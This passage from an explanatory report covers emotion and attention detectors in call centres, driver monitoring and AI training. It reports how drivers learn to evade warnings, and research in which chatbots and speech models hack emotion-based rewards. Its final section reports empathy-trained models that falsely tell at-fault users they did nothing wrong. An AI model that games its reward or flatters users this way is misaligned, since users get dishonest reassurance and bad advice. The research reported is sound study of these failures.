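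If the detector is wrong 20% of the time, faking raises an agent's chance of the bonus from 20% to 80%. That is worth £60, less than the effort, so the unfriendly agents stop faking. The rating becomes informative again, and the average bonus falls to £50. But friendly agents now miss their bonus one month in five because of the detector's errors. If the employer raised the bonus to £150, the faking would return, because the better chance would be worth £90, more than the effort.

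The employer should welcome the end of faking if it wants people who like the work and will stay, because faked friendliness makes them harder to identify. If it only wants customers to hear a pleasant voice, it has no reason to welcome the change, because everyone was already providing one under the perfect detector.

Real agents and customers also know much less than those in the models. The customers in Yu's model know how strongly the company rewards anger, whereas the British workers could not see the criteria for their scores. People who have to guess may exaggerate too much, exaggerate the wrong thing, or give up. The models show the direction of the incentives, but measuring how much people exaggerate would require data from actual calls.

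### Has scoring improved service?

The most useful evidence would be about the outcomes the score is supposed to improve, such as customers' own ratings, how many customers call again about the same problem, and how long agents stay. There is little evidence so far, and none of it isolates the effect of emotion scoring.

HomeServe told Bannon that customer satisfaction had risen slightly since it introduced its virtual agent, Charlie. The company also credited Charlie with cutting the average call by 36 seconds, or more than 10%. At that point, Charlie was answering calls, sending customers to the right department and booking repairs. It had not yet started scoring agents, so the scores can't explain these improvements.

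On turnover, Bannon cites a 2022 survey of 1,000 call-centre workers in which 65% of agents expected to leave their jobs within two years. The figure covers the whole industry and doesn't compare agents with and without emotion scores. Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University has found that workers are more likely to burn out, and find it harder to solve customers' problems, when an algorithm monitors them tightly, when they must follow a script or when they have little control over their work. This is a reason to worry about emotion scores, but call centres that use them often use scripts and tight monitoring too, so the effects are hard to separate.

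Emotion detection might also keep some people in their jobs. Yu compares a detector with human employees who judge customers' anger, and assumes that the anger wears the employees down and makes some of them quit. When these effects are large enough, the company does better if software takes the angry messages first, even if the software makes more mistakes. Here the software shields workers from angry customers rather than grading the workers' own cheerfulness.

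A large employer could test the effect of linking pay to the scores fairly cheaply. It could score every team's calls, link pay to the scores in a random half of the teams, and compare repeat calls and resignations between the two halves. If sentiment scores rose in the teams with score-linked pay but just as many of their customers had to call back, the employer would know that the incentive had made the tone of calls friendlier without improving the help customers got.

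## Does driver monitoring make drivers attentive?

Drowsiness and distraction are not emotions, and the EU's AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state. But a car that monitors its driver has much the same problem as a call centre that scores friendliness, because its sensors can detect only outward signs. Researchers have an advantage with drivers because they can compare the readings with reaction times, lane departures and crashes.

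### Eyes, head and hands

The driver-monitoring camera may sit behind the steering wheel or near the mirror. Euro NCAP awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, and its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes two main ways of looking away. A driver who turns his head towards the passenger makes an "owl" movement. One who moves only his eyes makes a "lizard" movement, which software that tracks only the head would miss.

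The usual measure of drowsiness is *PERCLOS*, the share of time the eyelids are at least 80% closed. If a driver's eyes are that far closed for six seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 0.10. PERCLOS mainly reflects slow eyelid droops rather than blinks.

Other systems have no camera and instead use a torque sensor to detect the small turning force that hands exert on the steering wheel. This force indicates that the driver is holding the wheel, but the sensor can't detect where the driver is looking.

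### Do drooping eyelids show sleepiness?

PERCLOS is better supported by evidence than most emotion scores. In the 1990s, a laboratory study for the US government compared several ways of detecting drowsiness and found PERCLOS the most reliable and valid, according to the summary report *PERCLOS*. The researchers checked it against a test of how often people lapse when responding to a signal as fast as they can. Other studies of sleep-deprived people in driving simulators have linked high PERCLOS to lane departures and crashes.

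Mallis, Maislin and colleagues (2000), in *Biobehavioral Responses to Drowsy Driving Alarms and Alerting Stimuli*, tested whether showing drivers this measure would keep them alert. Sixteen lorry drivers drove a simulator for about four hours after a normal night's work, once with feedback and once without. With feedback, a gauge went from green through amber to red as their eyelids drooped, and a tone could sound. If the drowsiness persisted, a voice told them to take corrective action, or the cab released a burst of peppermint scent with a buzzer. The lowest threshold for these further alerts was an average PERCLOS over three minutes that stayed above 0.10 for two minutes, but above 0.25 they came after half a minute.

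The feedback helped mostly on the return leg, when the drivers were sleepiest. They set off fewer alarms and left their lane less often than they would have without it. The lane result is more convincing, because drivers might avoid an alarm just by opening their eyes wide, but that wouldn't keep them in their lane.

But the drivers were apparently still sleepy. After the drive they took a ten-minute reaction test, and Mallis and colleagues found no significant difference in lapses between the two conditions. Drivers who had just received feedback rated themselves less sleepy before this test, but not after it. They seem to have kept themselves going by moving, for example by stretching. The report's abstract describes them as anticipating the alarm and moving to prevent it, but the detailed analysis showed no evidence that their movements clustered around the warnings.

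None of the drivers stopped to rest, although rest would have reduced their sleepiness more than stretching. The experiment discouraged stopping because it paid drivers for finishing on time and did not let them nap or drink coffee. Drivers also used the device for only one night, so some of the benefit may have come from novelty.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2018) applied PERCLOS to video of American drivers just before real crashes and found drowsiness in 8.8% to 9.5% of all the crashes and 10.6% to 10.8% of those severe enough to report to the police. These figures are far above the official ones, so a camera may well detect drowsiness that a police report leaves out. They don't show how much drooping eyelids raise the risk of a crash, because estimating that also requires knowing how often eyelids droop when drivers don't crash.

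### From a glance away to an emergency stop

A car that meets all of Euro NCAP's current criteria responds in stages when a driver travelling at 80 km/h looks down at the screen in the middle of the dashboard.

Within one second, and without telling her, the car makes its collision warning or automatic braking more sensitive, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. At this speed, the car travels about 4.5 metres in 0.2 seconds. After three to four seconds, the car classifies her as distracted and gives a visual warning together with a sound or vibration. If she hasn't looked up three seconds later, the car may treat her as unresponsive. It then gives a more urgent warning, and within another five seconds it takes over the steering and speed to stop or slow to a crawl. By then it may have travelled more than 250 metres since she first looked away.

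The driver can stop the sequence by looking up. The collision system returns to its normal setting once the car has classified her as attentive for a second or two, depending on how long she had looked away. The car can't detect whether she has noticed a cyclist ahead.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes a different sequence of warnings in 2020 Teslas using Autopilot. It began with a small icon of grey hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light. The hands then turned red and a tone sounded, first once and then twice. At the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Up to that point, the driver could reset the sequence by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or turning a dial, all of which are possible without looking at the road.

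### What drivers learned in a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published two studies of such systems with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024. Both looked at *partial automation*, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay ready to take over. Attention matters especially here because the driver has little to do until something goes wrong.

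In the Tesla study, 14 people with no experience of partial automation each drove a Model 3 for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), they drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first stage because the driver responded too slowly. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of those.

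Over the month, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. This figure alone can't show whether drivers became much more attentive or just learned how long they could ignore the car before its warnings escalated. The other measurements would differ depending on which explanation is right.

| Measurement | If attention improved | If drivers learned the timing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | Fewer | As many or more | Up 26% |
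| Escalated warnings | Fewer | Fewer | Down 64% |
| Looking away and doing other things around a reminder | Less | As much or more | More |
| Time before hands left the wheel again | Longer | Shorter | Shorter |

Every row of the results is consistent with drivers having learned the timing of the warnings. After the first week, they responded to the first reminder about half a second faster, then went back to what they had been doing. These findings don't depend on the car's own sensor, because trained annotators reviewed the video frame by frame, from ten seconds before each warning sequence to ten seconds after it.

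This may still have made them somewhat safer. Other research shows that crash risk grows with the length of a lapse, so several short lapses may be better than one long one. But if lapses become too frequent, the driver never fully catches up with the traffic between them. Mueller and colleagues also had no comparison group without reminders, which might have drifted even further. The percentages are rough because there were only 14 drivers, 12 of them men.

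The other study suggests that the automation itself makes drivers less attentive. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 people in the Boston area who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system also relied on a torque sensor. Drivers ate, groomed themselves and handled their phones more when Pilot Assist was on than when they drove unaided. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan reports that ten Volvo drivers in an earlier analysis were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

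Volvo updated the software twice during the 2024 study, so the drivers fell into groups of 10, 10 and 9. The last group had the most insistent reminders, with red icons and pulsing tones. Its drivers were also the most distracted, doing something else for more than 30% of the time that Pilot Assist was on. Their distraction was high from the start, while it rose during the month in the first two groups.

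This can't be blamed on the stronger reminders, because the researchers had recruited the last group for its high motorway mileage, and its training stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other groups heard more about its limits. But the result does show that stronger reminders don't guarantee attention. One driver in the last group often steered with a leg, even when the lane-centring was off.

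### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A camera would catch many of the drivers who satisfied the torque sensor while reading a message. It would help much less with a driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about an argument at work. Gaze shows where the driver is looking, but the driver also has to notice that the car in front is braking and decide what to do. Mueller and colleagues write that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

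Reagan and colleagues recorded the last Volvo group in hands-free conversation for 9.4% of its motorway driving. They did not count this as visual-manual distraction, since a driver can talk while looking ahead and holding the wheel. Euro NCAP requires monitoring to keep working while the driver talks, but awards no points for distinguishing an absorbing conversation from an idle one.

The European Commission's distraction rule covers only long glances away from the road. *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) explains that the technology was too immature to cover more. The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, which may cover repeated short glances and *cognitive distraction*, when the driver's mind is not on driving.

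### False alarms and hidden faces

A driver who gets many false alarms has good reason to ignore the system or turn it off. In the Tesla study, about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. These drivers may still have been inattentive, but the system wrongly registered their hands as off the wheel.

Eyelid measurements can also be wrong because drivers' eyes differ. Euro NCAP requires monitoring to work for drivers whose eyelids are anywhere from 6 to 12 millimetres apart when they are awake and attentive. Suppose a detector counted any eye open less than 2.4 millimetres as closed. That is 80% closure, the PERCLOS threshold, for a driver whose eyes normally open 12 millimetres, but only 60% for one whose eyes open 6 millimetres, so the car would judge the second driver drowsy too early. The car can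 correct for this by learning each driver's normal opening, and Euro NCAP allows up to ten minutes at the start of a journey for learning before the car must detect impairment. But if a driver is already drowsy when she sets off, the car could learn drooping eyelids as her normal state.

Carmakers must report how their systems perform, and Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests target values. These targets give an idea of what Euro NCAP considers realistic, but systems don't have to meet them to pass.

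| Condition | Share detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Long glance away, not for driving | 80% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 1 in 2 hours |
| Microsleep (eyes closed for 1–2 seconds) | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |
| Sleep (eyes closed for 3 seconds or more) | 40% | 1 in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours |

If someone drives 400 hours a year and is drowsy on 20 occasions, then at these rates the car would detect 8 of them and give 200 false drowsiness warnings, so about 96% of the warnings would be wrong. The same problem arises with rare angry callers. A driver who had learned from experience to ignore the warning would have reason to do so. The sleep warning would be false only about twice a year.

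The guidance suggests samples that are too small to confirm the lowest false-alert rates. It proposes 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving, but a system that gave no false alerts in 200 hours could still plausibly have a true rate as high as one in 67 hours. A false unresponsive-driver alert can end with the car stopping itself in traffic. For narrow eyes, the guidance suggests including at least one person whose eyelids are 6 to 8 millimetres apart, but testing one person can't show how well the software works for everyone with such eyes.

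Some drivers block the camera's view of their face, deliberately or not. Euro NCAP's list of obstacles includes hats, a long fringe, very dark sunglasses and a hand at the top of the wheel. Monitoring doesn't have to work despite these, but if it stops working, the car must alert the driver within ten seconds. EU law sets a lower minimum, requiring a failure signal at least when the sensor receives no light, so it might not require one for a translucent sticker over the lens. Torque sensors are even easier to defeat, because in principle a weight hung on one side of the wheel can supply the force they detect.

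### What the rules and ratings reward

The EU has required distraction warnings in new types of vehicle since July 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must warn a driver who looks down for longer than 3.5 seconds. The limit is 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The warning may intensify until the driver looks up. The driver may switch it off until the car next starts.

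The rule leaves several gaps. It covers a zone mostly below the windscreen, so a phone held up against the windscreen falls outside it. If the manufacturer counts one second of looking up as a return to the road, a driver who repeatedly looks down for three seconds and up for one would never get a warning, despite looking down three-quarters of the time.

Euro NCAP closes much of the second gap by also giving points to cars that warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. Such a car could warn this driver after about 13 seconds. A driver who learned this limit could still look away for 9 seconds in every 30.

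Approval under the EU rule depends partly on a staged test. A test driver, by default with no glasses, hat or beard, stares at places such as the glove box and his lap until the car warns him. The car fails if it gives no warning for the same spot in the first test and both retests. The manufacturer must design the system to minimise false alarms, but only missed warnings count in this test, so a car that beeped too readily could pass.

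Euro NCAP's test is harder to prepare for. Its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the tester to look at randomly chosen places while wearing a randomly chosen cap, hat, mask or pair of dark glasses. The tester also imitates sleep by closing his eyes for up to seven seconds in a moving car. Testers drive on public roads as well and note any irrelevant warnings, and Euro NCAP may withhold points if drivers would find the system seriously annoying. A Euro NCAP representative told the car magazine Auto Express that testers would vary the scenarios from 2026 because any game with rules has a trick to beat it.

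Even so, the tester is acting. He turns his head directly to the target within about half a second, whereas a real driver may glance around uncertainly, and a real sleeper's head may drop. Drowsiness is even harder to act, so Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's evidence for it. Goodhart's law can therefore affect the carmaker as well as the driver, since a company could tune its software to detect staged glances and make it worse at detecting natural ones.

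The most promising part of the ratings rewards what the car does when it detects an inattentive driver, such as preparing to brake earlier. These responses account for 17.5 of the 25 points for driver monitoring, and warnings account for the other 7.5. Euro NCAP lets a car that responds this way stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. Earlier braking doesn't sound an alarm that the driver might silence, and it can prevent a crash even if her attention never improves, though it still depends on the camera detecting that she looked away.

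### Drivers at work and the evidence from crashes

Employers can use the same readings to judge lorry and delivery drivers. TRL's *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* covers devices that fleets add to their vehicles and the information these give to managers and drivers. If a driver's bonus depends on few drowsiness alerts, he may be able to protect it by stretching and widening his eyes, while stopping for a nap would make the delivery late. The lorry drivers in the simulator faced a similar choice and kept driving. An employer who wanted rested drivers would have to pay for the stop, or at least not penalise it.

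A fleet could test its driver-monitoring scores by comparing them with crash records. Some advertisers make a similar check against sales, but few call centres appear to compare sentiment scores with anything outside the call. Insurers pay for crashes, so they have both the records and a reason to study them.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with the partial automation system ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash-avoidance features. Something else probably explains much of the difference, such as automatic braking or the kind of people who buy the better-equipped car. The difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for ProPILOT Assist, as on fast ones, where they are most likely to switch it on.

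Nobody has yet shown by comparing insurance claims that driver monitoring prevents crashes. Many models went on sale both shortly before and shortly after the European deadlines for including distraction warnings. Researchers could compare claims for the two versions, as long as the manufacturer hadn't improved the brakes at the same time.

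## What do learning systems do when a detected emotion is their reward?

Programs can adapt to an emotion detector when its output is their reward. Researchers have trained programs on people's smiles, the mood of people's messages and the reactions of simulated users. They have also trained speech software on a detector's ratings of the software's own voice.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the program's rule for choosing what to do. A chatbot's policy gives each possible next word a probability, based on the conversation so far. Training also accounts for later reward, so a chatbot can learn to ask a dull question if the answer usually leads to a cheerful exchange two turns later.

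### Learning from faces

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) simulated a task for a prosthetic arm. The program chose a grip and moved towards an object, and if the grip was wrong, the user pushed a button that gave the program a reward of −5. One version of the program received data on the object and the grip, while another received only the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth. When every object was new, the user pushed the button an average of 137 times over 15 rounds with the version that used facial data, compared with 624 times with the other. The version with facial data had learned to keep switching grips until the user made an approving face.

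The reward here was the button, and the user's face only helped the program predict it. The only user had practised and had been told to make clear, repeatable expressions.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum trained a program to play a Super Mario game. Visitors pressed separate keys for approval and disapproval while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the program, although it learned only from the key presses. These visitors exaggerated their expressions. A leaderboard showing how relatives and friends were doing also made visitors' faces more expressive.

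Afterwards, a network predicted from two seconds of video which key a visitor had pressed. It was right 66% of the time for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, and 78% for those with both. When the researchers retrained the program on these predictions instead of the keys, it did clearly better than with random feedback only for the group with both. Exaggeration made the faces easier to read because the visitors wanted the program to learn, whereas a customer who exaggerates anger to get a refund makes their actual emotion harder to read.

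For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues recorded the unprompted reactions of 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 or 5 for a collision. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's points, so the researchers knew which outcomes the viewers wanted. They could therefore train a network to estimate the points from viewers' reactions without assuming that a smile meant approval. Ten new people then each watched a taxi that learned from their reactions, and it did better than random driving in nine of the ten sessions.

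The faces were hard to interpret. When six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to work out which objects were worth most, only one did clearly better than chance. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know about such a system could fake reactions to manipulate it, and that others could use it to make advertisements and political messages more persuasive.

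In these three experiments, faces helped a program learn a task. Li and colleagues describe a robot language tutor for preschoolers that used detected emotion itself as the reward. It combined estimates of the children's valence and engagement into a single number, and over two months with 34 children it learned to vary how it motivated each child.

The drawing system in *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) also optimized for viewers' facial expressions, but without reinforcement learning. The researchers recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained one network to predict which expressions a sketch would cause. A second network then altered sketches to improve the predicted reaction. In a blind comparison that was not used in training, 79 people chose the new sketches 2,843 times and the original system's sketches 1,770 times (62% to 38%).

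Viewers had also smiled at a scribble, at the idea of a computer drawing and at their own faces on the screen. These smiles probably did little harm because most would have occurred whatever the sketch looked like, so the network could not get more of them by changing the drawing. The network also had fewer than 70 examples for each type of sketch and altered the sketches only once, which left it little opportunity to learn to exploit the reward.

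### A penalty for straying

A chatbot that aims only for reward may end up writing things nobody would say. Developers often prevent this by starting from a model that already writes sensible text and penalising the trained model for moving away from it. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots to maximise

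*L*(*q*) = E[*r*(τ)]/*c* − D_KL[*q*(τ) ‖ *p*(τ)]

Here τ is a sequence of words, *q* is its probability under the trained policy, and *p* is its probability under the starting model. The first term is the average reward *r* divided by a constant *c*. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty*, the average of log(*q*/*p*) over the sequences that the trained policy produces. A sequence that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, each time the policy produces it. A smaller *c* gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty.

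When a model chooses among complete replies, the policy that maximises this expression gives each reply a probability proportional to *p* × exp(*r*/*c*). The table applies this formula to three invented replies to a user who has had a bad day. The third is a string of nonsense that happens to get a very high score from the emotion detector.

| Reply | Reward | Starting model | Trained, *c* = 2 | Trained, *c* = 0.5 |
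|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What happened?" | 1 | 80% | 60% | 1% |
| "I'm so glad you told me!" | 3 | 20% | 40% | 14% |
| Nonsense | 10 | 0.0001% | 0.007% | 85% |

Without a penalty, the model would always write the nonsense. With *c* = 2 it almost never does, because the starting model hardly ever would. If *c* is too small, the model writes the nonsense anyway. The penalty also does little to prevent the shift towards gushing replies, since the starting model already writes them fairly often. The penalty keeps a chatbot's language plausible, but it doesn't rule out insincere replies or bad advice.

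### The cheerful chatbot

Jaques and colleagues built their chatbots on small networks that predate today's large language models. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website, collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply, and trained new bots on these records. A bot trained this way can't try out a new reply to see how people react, so it may badly overestimate the reward for replies that are rare in the records. Because it chooses the reply with the highest estimate, it tends to choose the overestimated ones.

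Most of the bot's reward came from users' reactions. A network that predicts emojis from text estimated the sentiment of each user message, and the bot got more reward if the mood improved during the conversation. It also got reward for long conversations, long user messages, staying close to the user's meaning, and laughter. The researchers measured laughter by counting occurrences of "ha", which would include those in "what" and "that" if the rule were applied literally. The bot also got half a point for using a question word and another half for a question mark.

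Without the KL penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 words or symbols, in broken English such as "where did you say to me?" This reward hacking mainly exploited the rule that rewarded the bot's own questions, not the emotion detector. The bot could earn those points without any reaction from the user.

With the penalty, the bots wrote more realistic sentences and became polite, supportive and cheerful. They told users that they were glad or happy, and users tended to reply similarly. Ninety paid raters chatted with the bots and graded quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy from 1 to 7 each, for a total between 5 and 35. The basic bot without a penalty scored 11.9, and the best version with a penalty scored 14.7.

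The researchers also trained bots on one reward at a time, all with the penalty.

| Reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 |
| Bot's own questions | 14.71 |
| Length of user's messages | 13.70 |
| Improvement in sentiment | 13.60 |
| Length of conversation | 13.57 |
| User's up and down votes | 13.00 |
| Laughter | 12.98 |
| Similarity of meaning | 12.43 |

The bot trained on sentiment scored highest, though it averaged only about 3 out of 7 per scale. It drew more positive messages from new users and beat the bot trained on votes, which users seldom cast. But the published margins of error are about 1.5 points either way, so its lead over the bot rewarded for asking questions could easily be chance.

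The bots trained on emotional rewards drew more positive reactions than the model they started from, but their quality ratings were no higher. Jaques and colleagues conclude that the rewards did not fully capture what makes a good conversation.

Users may simply have been being polite. When a bot said it was happy that the user was not alone, the user replied, "oh thanks, that's very nice of you!" Most people would thank someone for a kind remark whether or not it cheered them up. Alternatively, the bots may have put users in a better mood while the conversation remained otherwise as poor as before.

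### Choosing among twenty replies

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues used data including 3.1 million messages that people wrote to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, between August 2022 and January 2023. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond to a reply. One predicted whether the user's next message would be joyful and at least five words long, and another predicted whether the user would respond at all. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the program picked the one with the highest classifier score.

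Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost. A language model judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| Replies chosen for | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Predicted joy | 9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |
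| Prediction that the user replies | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Prediction of a message of 20 words or more | 12 points | 17% | 12.5% |

Choosing replies for joy halved the share that were controversial, while choosing them for continued conversation raised it. Pang and colleagues suggest that the second method may have favoured replies that provoked people into answering. An emotional target can be safer than an engagement target because an angry answer counts as engagement but not as joy.

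Rewarding joy also had drawbacks. The share of replies that asked for information rose from 32.5% to 49%, and the share that did so off topic rose from 3% to 8%. The researchers also note that avoiding controversy may prevent serious conversations, for example about injustice or something bad that has happened to the user. A user who wants to talk about a bereavement will probably not write a joyful message, however good the reply.

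This was very mild optimization. Choosing the best of 20 candidates can make a reply at most 20 times as likely as before, because the original model still has to produce it. The nonsense reply in the earlier example, which had a one-in-a-million chance, would appear at most 20 times in a million. The chatbot did not change, so it could not gradually learn to produce replies the classifier scored highly. Pang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on the same predictions might need protection against reward hacking. The comparison relied on outsiders' judgments, so it shows that outsiders preferred the replies, but not that BlenderBot's users became more joyful.

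### Simulated users

Reinforcement learning needs many conversations, which are slow and expensive to collect from real people. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate the users instead. Each simulated user had a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

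Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained with this reward on 500 scenarios. Its score on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of emotional support, rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%.

But the benchmark uses the same kind of simulator as the training, and by default the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both. A model that learned to please DeepSeek-V3's characters would score well whether or not it could comfort a person. On casual conversations, which the training had not covered, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. When simulated users were more reserved and harder to please, the best model scored 59.6. That drop shows how much the result depends on the simulator's settings, but it does not prove overfitting, since the reserved users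 were meant to be difficult.

Wang and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable" because the simulator gives reasons for each change in the score. A reader can check those reasons but can't tell from them whether a real person would have reacted the same way. The researchers also argue that the model did not hack the reward by simply writing longer replies, which rules out one form of reward hacking. The model used praise and what they call deep empathy more often, and it rarely gave advice. They regard this as genuine empathy, but a simulator that scores praise too highly could have produced the same change.

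Such simulators may be unrealistic. *OdysSim* (2026) tested how realistically language models play customers in retail and airline conversations. Some leading assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the least realistic, probably because they are trained to be helpful and agreeable. If the simulator used in emotional training is also too agreeable, the model will learn that people are easy to console.

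*EIBench* (2026) tries to make empty kindness less rewarding by telling its simulated users not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly. A token gesture can change anger or trust by only one or two points, while a reply that addresses the problem can change them by up to eight. However, these instructions still reflect the researchers' idea of how people calm down. Stricter simulators can also make training worse. When Wang and colleagues trained on more reserved simulated users, their best model's benchmark score fell from 79.2 to 66.4, perhaps because it rarely got enough reward to discover what worked.

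### Telling people they did nothing wrong

A more revealing test of this kind of training, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026), found that 24.6% of RLVER's 500 simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The model being trained isn't told which users these are. It could learn to identify them and reassure only them, or become more likely to reassure everyone.

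The researchers retrained the same Qwen model several times, varying only the share of validation-seeking users, from 0% to 50%. They then gave each version 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two language models checked whether each reply told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault on their part. The models' judgments agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 150 replies.

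The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. With each increase of 10 percentage points in validation-seekers' share of the training group, endorsement rose by about 3 points according to one judge and 4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty made little difference. Compared with the original model, the versions trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers endorsed posters who were at fault 13 percentage points more often. The increase was 11 points when posters asked to be told directly if they were wrong.

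Zhang and colleagues separated two influences on the endorsement rate and found that only one had changed for the worse. The model had become readier to endorse anyone, but it was no worse at distinguishing posters who were at fault from those who were not. The original model endorsed 61% of the posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were. If it distinguished the two groups equally well but became ready enough to endorse 75% of the first, it would endorse about 49% of the second.

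The KL penalty did not prevent this, but it was a weak one. A penalty on unlikely language also does little to stop a model from saying "You did nothing wrong," because that is an ordinary sentence. Among versions that had moved equally far from the starting model, those trained with more validation-seekers endorsed more people who were at fault, so drift alone does not explain the change.

Replacing the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation didn't solve the problem either. Increasing the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% still raised endorsement by 13 points for people at fault who had asked for honesty, compared with 17 under the emotion reward. The rater had no access to the user's goal or emotion score, but it could read the simulated users' replies, so it probably gave higher ratings when they sounded pleased.

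When the model was told each user's goal during training, it mostly learned to target users who wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. This protects people who want criticism, but those who want reassurance get even worse advice.

Common tests of flattery and empathy missed the change. One counts any warm reply as validating, even if the reply also points out the user's fault. Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than their starting models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The rate rose only 3 to 6 points for one RLVER model, but it rose from 30% to 64% for Kardia-R1. These models also differ from their starting models in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the cause.

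Real people wrote the posts, but they did not receive the replies, and the users in training were simulated. The experiment shows what a model learns when some users reward reassurance, but not how many real users would do so or how they would feel after a week of acting on the advice.

### A voice that fools its detector

Speech software can also learn from an emotion detector, but here the detector scores the software's own voice. A developer requests a sentence in a sad voice, and the reward is high if the detector classifies the result as sad. No person's emotions are involved, which makes it easier to see what happens to the detector.

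*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a method that directly calculates how each small change in the speech would affect the detector's score. This is far more efficient than trying different versions and keeping the best, but it also finds the detector's weaknesses quickly. The software began to produce mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which raised the score but made the speech sound worse.

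The researchers then made the detector harder to fool in three ways. They softened its training labels, so a clip labelled "sad" counted as 92% sad and 2% each of the other four emotions, which discourages extreme confidence. They also mixed pieces of different recordings and blended their labels, so the score would change gradually between emotions. Finally, they searched for the small distortions that most confused the detector and trained it to give the right answer despite them.

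Twenty native speakers of Mandarin rated samples from 1 to 5. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Trained on emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| Rewarded by the ordinary detector | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| Rewarded by the hardened detector | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

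The ordinary detector's reward seems to have made the speech more expressive but less natural than training on recordings alone, although the intervals for naturalness overlap and the drop of 0.11 could be chance. The intervals for the ordinary and hardened detectors also overlap slightly, but if the ratings are independent, the difference is 0.20 ± 0.16, so hardening the detector probably helped. Listeners also heard more emotion in the version with clicks than in the original, which suggests that the software had learned some real expression along with the tricks.

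The hardened detector also recognised emotion more accurately in three collections of recordings. On one of them, a set of Mandarin speech, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 81.7%. Wang and colleagues regard this as evidence that the detector is harder to hack. But the recordings did not come from software trained to score well on it, so the listeners' ratings are the more relevant test. Longer training might still expose a weakness that the three repairs did not fix.

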